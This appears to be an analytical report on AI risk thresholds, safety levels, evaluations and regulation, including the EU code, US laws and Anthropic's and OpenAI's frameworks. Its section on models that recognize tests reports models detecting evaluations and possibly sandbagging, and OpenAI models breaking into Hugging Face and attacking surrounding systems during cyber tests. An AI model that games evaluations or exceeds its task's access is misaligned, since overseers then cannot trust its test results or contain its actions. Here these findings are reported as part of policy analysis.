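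Companies must also estimate the "probability and severity of harm" for each danger. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with the usual company practice of comparing test results with capability thresholds without estimating risk. Under the code, the estimate can be as simple as one word, such as "moderate", or a pair of ratings, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". As with WHO's grid for laboratories, companies don't have to define "unlikely" numerically. A company must consider its estimate when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it can define the tiers by capability alone.

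Researchers at CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, point out that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. But the company has to decide beforehand, which makes it harder to relax the standard as a release date approaches. It can still revise its framework if it records what it changed and why.

European officials get more to examine than Californian officials do. The Commission's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework and, before a model goes on the market, a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. How well the office can check these arguments depends on its staff. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI.

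| Text | Who sets the thresholds | Are several levels required? | Who checks | How likelihood comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, 2023 | Companies | No | Companies, with outside checks encouraged | "Risk thresholds", with no required probability |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies, with advice | No | Companies, with outside involvement as appropriate | Severe risks that companies deem "intolerable" |
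| California's SB 53, 2025 | Companies | No | Companies, with summaries and incident reports to the state | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2026 | Companies | No | Companies, with reports to a new state office | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| EU code, 2025 | Companies | Yes, for the main dangers | Companies and usually outside evaluators, with reports to the AI Office | An estimate of probability, in numbers or words |

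### Counting computations

Legislators also needed a simple rule for which models to cover, and they chose the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while the California and New York laws use a threshold of 10²⁶. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days, and 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ in the same time.

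A developer can predict this total before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it by knowing roughly how many chips the developer used and for how long. California has asked its Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for one that people outside the company can verify.

However, the total number of training operations is a poor guide to danger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms were making training about 2.8 times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic used in its 2024 policy. At that rate, developers could match a 10²⁶-operation model three years later with about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. Bengio and colleagues add that recent improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training and from letting models use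 more computing power on each answer. California counts the later training towards the total, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier, would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well.

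These thresholds work better for deciding who has to write a framework. A town could similarly decide to inspect every tree over 50 years old, because the council can look up when it planted them and older trees tend to be taller, but someone would still have to look at each tree.

### Proposals to block dangerous models

Neither state law lets officials block the release of a model they consider too dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving governments a way to do this. The company had introduced AI Safety Levels less than three years earlier, but didn't ask governments to adopt them. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

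These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a report on the remaining risk at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. In one version of the proposal, a government agency could act if either the developer or the evaluator found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that fines would depend on a developer's global revenue.

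The trigger is therefore the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic didn't define "significant", but it suggested ways to limit the agency's discretion, such as requiring the agency to go to court or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

In October, Politico obtained a more specific version, a draft bill that Anthropic was offering to members of Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in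 Washington.

No evaluator can predict the damage from a new model precisely enough to tell which side of the cut-off it falls on. This is a more serious problem than the one TechSpot raised when it mocked the cut-off for excluding $999 million of damage and 49 deaths. TechSpot's objection is weak because any threshold has cases just below it. The Torino scale separates a 0.9% chance of an impact from a 1% chance, and it is still useful.

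The judge would also have to decide how likely the harm must be. If the judge requires only that a model could conceivably kill 50 people, the government could probably block any very capable model. If the judge requires a probability, the company's lawyers can attack the evaluator's figure as a guess. A shared capability threshold would at least give the judge something to check, such as whether novices using the model had managed the hard steps of making a pathogen.

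The draft would let evaluators take payment from the company they evaluate, as long as this didn't affect their independence. Anthropic had warned in June that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. The draft would also prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model, which would benefit Anthropic. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the US government limited the use of two Anthropic models in June over the company's objections.

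Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since outlined a broader law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because developers and governments can change the odds. This is a good reason not to treat any forecast as inevitable, but odds that people can change are still open to estimation. Insurers estimate the odds of a car crash even though drivers can lower them by slowing down.

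### International efforts and China

The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but without a common scale, the audit won't show whether one company's thresholds are as strict as another's.

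Britain, where official interest in thresholds began, is now seeking an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The prime minister's office announced in November 2026 that the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The announced topics don't include a shared set of hazard levels.

The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline can be useful without hazard levels, since either government can describe an accident in plain words. It would be harder to warn the other government about a model that hasn't yet caused harm, because the two countries grade danger differently.

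In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, published a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, with yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable danger. A few months later, a Chinese standards committee issued national guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which suggests grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. The same model could therefore receive different grades in a hospital and in a video game, much as WHO recommends different precautions for different work with the same virus. If a Chinese official told an American official that a model had entered the yellow zone, the American would have no agreed way to tell whether it needed ASL-3 safeguards.

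## Can a test show which level a model has reached?

To find out whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, a company has to turn the threshold's wording into a test, choose a score that counts as a warning, run the test and decide what the result means. Each step takes judgment, so two companies could agree on the wording and still give the same model different levels.

### From wording to decision

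A threshold might describe a model that could copy itself and gather resources if nobody tried to stop it. Testers don't want to release a model to find out whether it can do this, so they write a set of smaller tasks that it would need to master. A model met one early numerical trigger if it solved at least half of a set of autonomy tasks, each in at least 10% of attempts.

A model could reach that trigger with an average success rate of 5%, by solving half the tasks one time in ten and never solving the rest. If surviving on its own required completing three of the tasks it sometimes solves in a row, and success on one didn't affect the others, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A low trigger makes sense as an early warning, but a model that reaches it can still be far below the threshold.

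Luck also affects the result. Suppose testers run each of 20 tasks ten times and give credit for any task the model solves at least once. Model A solves ten of the tasks one time in ten, so it meets the trigger. But it has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs of any one of those tasks, and only about a 1% chance of getting credit for all ten. Model B solves every task one time in fifteen, which is below the required rate, yet it will set off the warning more often than not. If testers ran each task a hundred times and gave credit only for ten or more successes, Model B would almost certainly not set off the warning, but Model A would usually not set it off either.

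The testers also have to choose a suitable set of tasks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) look for tests that the best models are not yet close to mastering, that independent groups have validated and that bear directly on the danger. They reject Cybench, a well-known set of hacking exercises, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. When scores are that high, the test can no longer distinguish a worrying model from a very worrying one.

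The wording of a threshold often gives testers little to measure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without any measurable condition. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so the companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

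A low test score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI describes its test results only as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, though it had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparing the safeguards early because upcoming models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, at ASL-2.

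The safeguards against misuse include classifiers, separate programs that monitor what users type and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related help. They target long, detailed assistance, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

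OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 in August 2025. Anterola and colleagues report that the company treated the model as High in biology while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Google DeepMind, however, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its biological threshold. The published levels don't show whether Gemini was less capable than its rivals or Google was more willing to conclude that a model was below the threshold.

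One reason for the uncertainty is that different biology tests point in different directions. OpenAI reported these results for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Test | What OpenAI compared the model with | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | The median expert, 22.1% | Above |
| 108 questions about errors in published lab protocols | A consensus of experts, 54% | Below |
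| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | A consensus of experts, 80% | Below, though a more powerful version got 81.67% |
| Picking out the one protein in five that binds to a target | 50% correct | Minimal ability |
| Designing DNA sequences | Beating a free design program 80% of the time | Well below |

The median expert is much easier to beat than a consensus of experts, so the choice of comparison can decide whether a model appears to have passed. None of the scores directly measures "meaningful help for a novice", which is what OpenAI's threshold describes. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.5 as High.

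A more direct method is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, ran this test with teams planning hypothetical biological attacks, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic reports uplift in its trials as a ratio, and set 2.0 in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that these were small trials with no published margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A score of 1.97 is therefore very little evidence that the true ratio is below 2.

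### What an official can infer from a precautionary level

When a company assigns levels as a precaution, a high level is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability. A company that moves a model up a level only after demonstrating the ability might catch 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag 1 harmless model, so an official could assume that a model at the higher level very probably has the ability. A company that moves up every model in which it can't rule out the ability might catch all 10, along with 30 harmless ones. Its models are better protected, but only a quarter of those at the higher level have the ability.

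An official therefore needs to know both what level a company assigned and why. The reason is easily lost when other people repeat the classification. A table by Anterola and colleagues lists Opus 4 as having "crossed" Anthropic's lower biological threshold, with "precautionary" in brackets, although Anthropic had said only that it didn't know whether the model had crossed it.

Anthropic has since gone from assigning a level as a precaution to finding that a model has reached it. Its lower threshold, now called CB-1, covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its upper one, CB-2, covers help with new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, without asserting that the model had them. In September it wrote that it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them.

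A level assigned as a precaution is also less useful for comparing models once most new models receive it. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) rated an Instant model High in both biology and cybersecurity for the first time. A few months later, OpenAI gave the same two ratings to all three versions of GPT-5.6.

### When the wording fails

In April 2026 Anthropic found that the wording of its upper threshold, CB-2, didn't work. The threshold then covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" provided significant help of this kind if the threshold was read literally. It still judged Opus 4.7 to be below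 CB-2 because the literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind. Anterola and colleagues, who quote the card, add that Anthropic was not confident about how to apply the lower threshold either.

Anthropic then revised the wording. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes the new test as whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, which is plausible because helping with one small part of a project is very different from replacing its rarest experts.

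But the revision mattered for the next models. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the April wording, saying so would have been close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and gave only vetted customers direct access.

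Writing about earlier revisions, Stelling and colleagues warned that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a weakened commitment when companies don't explain their changes. Anthropic did explain this change, but an official comparing its April and September classifications would be comparing results under different definitions.

### Two models on one simulated network

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because testers can build a practice network and let a model attack it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, starting after the attacker has gained access. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

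Two models finished it in the spring of 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23. Anterola and colleagues compare them using success counts of 6 in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, but published figures vary.

| Source | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | Not reported | 3 of 10 |
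| OpenAI, April 2026 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |
| AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the 6 of 10 is for a newer version of the model, so the comparison of 2 with 6 doesn't use only April results. Anterola and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5's 2 of 10, but the online card gives 1 of 10.

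With only ten attempts, these differences are weaker evidence than they seem. A result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56% (95% interval), and 6 in 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in six. Anterola and colleagues report that both models finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

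Zero successes in ten attempts is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%. But a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about a third of the time. It takes 59 straight failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

The result also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million had improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving with more than 100 million. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with a billion, which a well-funded attacker could pay for.

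The network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A model can meet OpenAI's High threshold by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, but finishing this simulation wouldn't be enough to show that it can do so. A model can also meet the threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, for which OpenAI has other tests.

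Only OpenAI had a cyber threshold that the results could trigger. It kept GPT-5.5 at High, strengthened its safeguards and invited security professionals to apply for access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had no such threshold but still did not release Mythos Preview to the public. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's rules, describes this as a separate judgment about cyber risk that the policy did not require. An official looking only at the levels would not have guessed that Anthropic would restrict release more than OpenAI did.

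### A common minimum threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company accept the same minimum thresholds and measure them in the same way, though a company could set stricter ones for itself. A model would cross the lowest cyber threshold, and need stronger safeguards, once it could complete all of The Last Ones. Testers would set the token limit at 100 million, use the same supporting software for every model and decide the number of attempts in advance. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April, so the two companies' formal obligations would no longer have differed. The case for the threshold doesn't depend on the paper's separate estimates of expected harm.

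A single success is enough to satisfy the rule, although Anterola and colleagues meant it to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter. They would apply the threshold only when the lower end of the interval is above zero, but one success in ten attempts already puts it at about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore cross the threshold 40% of the time in ten attempts and 92% of the time in fifty, so a company hoping to avoid stronger safeguards would want as few attempts as possible.

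Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would protect better against lucky results, because a model would then need at least 3 successes in 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 would meet that requirement on AISI's May figure but not on OpenAI's or the one Anterola and colleagues used, so officials would also need an agreed record of the results.

Anterola and colleagues argue that models first completed the simulation at the point where OpenAI had independently identified a meaningful threshold. But OpenAI had already begun treating GPT-5.3-Codex, which never finished the simulation, as High in February 2026. The proposed minimum would have taken effect about two months after OpenAI's own rule, which is acceptable for a minimum but gives less warning.

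The test may not stay useful for long. By May, AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview had also completed AISI's other practice network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI was also developing harder tests with active defenders. If every leading model can finish The Last Ones, officials will need a new test and agreement on a new trigger. Anterola and colleagues partly anticipate this by proposing higher thresholds for finding flaws in real software and for breaking into well-protected targets. For the flaw-finding threshold, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, where the best published success rate was about 20%.

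An independent tester with access to the models could run all of these tests. Checking a company's safeguards would be harder, because it requires private information such as how often banned users get back in. No public body can currently enforce the common threshold.

In biology, Anterola and colleagues found no test on which to base a minimum, because no existing test is hard enough for current models, validated across companies and broad enough to cover everything an attacker would have to do. Questions about planning are now too easy for the best models, and there are few good tests of practical work. The researchers suggest combining expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, with extra attention to the stages that hold attackers back most. Nobody has yet collected these estimates. There are also no past attacks of this kind to check them against, so a biological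 threshold would have much the same problem as the forecasts of catastrophe.

For automated AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for at least three months, equivalent to 15 months of normal progress in three. Testers would measure progress with benchmark scores, which outsiders could check. But testers could confirm the acceleration only after it had lasted three months, and they would still have to show that a particular model had caused it.

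### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

The evidence for OpenAI's classification of Astra is much stronger than the evidence in most of the biological cases. OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-5.5 by having it look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. The model found promising leads but produced no working attack of critical severity, so OpenAI ruled out its Critical level. OpenAI also placed GPT-5.6 below Critical. With Astra, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a finding in less than four weeks.

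In those weeks, OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The testers suspected that it might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it then found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

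A demonstration like this is far more convincing than a quiz score, but interpreting it still requires judgment. For unknown flaws, OpenAI's Critical threshold requires success against "many" critical systems. The company's published account describes successes against one browser and one operating system, plus the benchmark results, which OpenAI decided were enough.

Outsiders can't easily check the finding, partly because OpenAI was still reporting the two flaws from the benchmark to the software's maintainers. Publishing the full evidence before the maintainers fixed the flaws would have put users at risk. Astronomers, by contrast, can publish an asteroid's orbit without making a collision more likely. An independent evaluator could examine the evidence for Astra in private, but the public would have to trust the evaluator.

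OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's public release, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. OpenAI had kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a smaller group. The benchmark scores came from a version with that access, so the Critical level describes what the model can do with fewer restrictions than ordinary users have.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these tests depend on the model performing as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit test loopholes, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

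Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 showed signs of noticing that it was being tested. In 22.1% of samples, the model said it was probably being tested for alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) or gave a similar sign. The figures for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. These tests did not measure biological or cyber ability, and a model that notices a test won't necessarily underperform on it.

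Apollo also checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In one test it gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50%, and the model scored 99.6% anyway. But GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognizing the test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to sandbag, so it may have answered honestly because it detected the test.

Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was very poor at changing this reasoning on request. When the reasoning ran to 50,000 characters, the model followed instructions such as avoiding certain words only 0.2% of the time. A model with so little control over its written reasoning would probably struggle to hide a plan to underperform, though it could still recognize a test without writing that down.

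Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, threatens a finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability much more than a finding that it has one. Astra, for example, could not have faked a working attack on a browser. Anthropic's biological trials are vulnerable to sandbagging, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have seemed less helpful than its predecessor because it recognized the trial. Companies that treat a model as dangerous until they can rule out the danger still rely on its failures in tests as evidence that it lacks the capability.

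Models can also cheat. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test, the company built a trap from that test's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI concluded, but a more capable model might also be better at spotting a trap.

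## Why did Anthropic move away from AI Safety Levels?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, less than two and a half years after introducing AI Safety Levels. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), recommends that developers make "a strong case for safety, rather than AI Safety Levels". The company wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or on which safeguards would then be enough. Some of its reasons would apply to any system of hazard levels, including one run by a government, while others apply only to promises by a single company.

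### What version 3.0 requires

The policy still has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and one for help with new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access to sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies, and the fourth covers automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic describes both its own plan and what it thinks every developer should do.

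At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects will satisfy the recommendation.

Anthropic's plan differs more from its recommendation at the research threshold. It recommends security that could withstand very capable attackers, including top-tier states. Its own plan is to fund exploratory security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems. It adds that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

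Asking for an argument instead of a list of controls lets a developer use a better safeguard that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. It would like third parties, probably through regulation, to decide which arguments are adequate. WHO accepted a similar loss of uniformity when it replaced fixed laboratory levels with local risk assessments.

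Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. It assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

### What remains of the levels

Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels to describe the protections it maintains for existing models, according to an appendix that remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). It no longer uses them to define protections for future abilities, because it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". The company's first Risk Report, from February, also has a section on its ASL-2 and ASL-3 protections.

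The surviving ASL-3 protections include:

- classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used
- access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers
- continuing attempts to find ways around the safeguards, including rewards for outsiders who find them
- security controls

Anthropic may change the details but promises to keep the protections at least as strong. If a model reaches the upper weapons threshold, Anthropic will apply the protections to a wider range of uses.

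Anthropic has dropped ASL-4 and higher levels. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the research organization GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had never clearly defined these levels. An official can still ask whether a model has ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic no longer has a higher level for more dangerous models.

### Problems with the levels themselves

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like.

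In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes a similar problem with biological risk. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone" and thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

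A government agency could decide in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, but it would have the same difficulty getting conclusive evidence. The grey zone is also a problem for Anthropic's replacement for the levels. A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous will struggle to argue that the model is safe, unless the argument relies on safeguards rather than on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities.

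Anthropic also objects to listing safeguards years ahead. Karnofsky worries that the work on ASL-3 security concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's computers, rather than on many small fixes that would protect against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it should stop even sophisticated technical staff with authorized access from stealing a model's weights. In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees.

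This objection is a good one against detailed lists for abilities that nobody has seen yet, but it is weaker against levels for familiar dangers. Biologists can specify the doors and airflow of a BSL-3 laboratory because they have decades of experience with the pathogens, and they revise their manual as they learn more. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that could replace a company's whole research staff.

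Anthropic had raised a more basic objection in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to define tests for the next level before reaching the current one. It wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This objection applies to a single overall scale for a model, but not to separate levels for each danger, which OpenAI uses.

### Problems with one company acting alone

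Anthropic also argues that if it paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

A company that stops to build safeguards can fall behind rivals that don't, but this is not a reason to reject hazard levels. A law could prevent it by imposing the same levels on every developer, although developers in other countries might still escape the law.

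Anthropic replaced its general commitment with some promises that depend on its competitors. When it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the research threshold, it will delay development if necessary to contain catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all the competitors that have such models, or are about to, can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors and one of them can't make a strong safety argument. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and the second promise requires strong safety arguments from all of them.

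Karnofsky's other complaint is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find its models harmless. People generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers if a model reached either upper threshold, CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would get there within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection that fast without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as disruptive. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments.

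The pressure exists because the company that decides whether a model has reached a level also pays for the safeguards. NASA, by contrast, doesn't have to shut anything down when an asteroid reaches level 3. A law wouldn't remove the pressure if companies still assessed themselves. A company can resist it, as OpenAI did when it later declared that Astra had reached its top cyber level, but OpenAI's partial pauses were a much smaller burden than a halt lasting years.

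Anthropic's solution was to commit itself to doing less when it finds that a model has passed a threshold. This should make it easier for the company to admit such a finding, but it also weakens the consequences. An independent assessor could reduce the conflict of interest without weakening them.

### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate, but did not commit it to pausing.

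Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The evidence includes an old online exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the 2023 commitment. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment.

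Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he credits the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he wants Anthropic to describe its new plans as intentions, not commitments, because the company has shown that it will revise commitments it comes to regret.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He says he always regarded the policy as a first version and never expected it to produce a voluntary pause. In his view, pausing alone in the grey zone would look like a false alarm, because Anthropic couldn't show others convincing evidence of danger.

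Karnofsky also argues that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 goal of making safeguards hard to get around got many departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise have stalled. ASL-4 seemed so far out of reach that it did not create the same urgency. However, Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards under a policy that called for a pause if it failed. Karnofsky thinks the main motivation was the prospect of public embarrassment and pressure from the company's leaders. If he is wrong, the new Roadmap will be less effective than the old policy.

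Williams and Freund initially had a rather negative view of the new policy but came to see it more favorably. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also argue that if competition is the main obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company's June proposal to let governments block dangerous models was a step in that direction.

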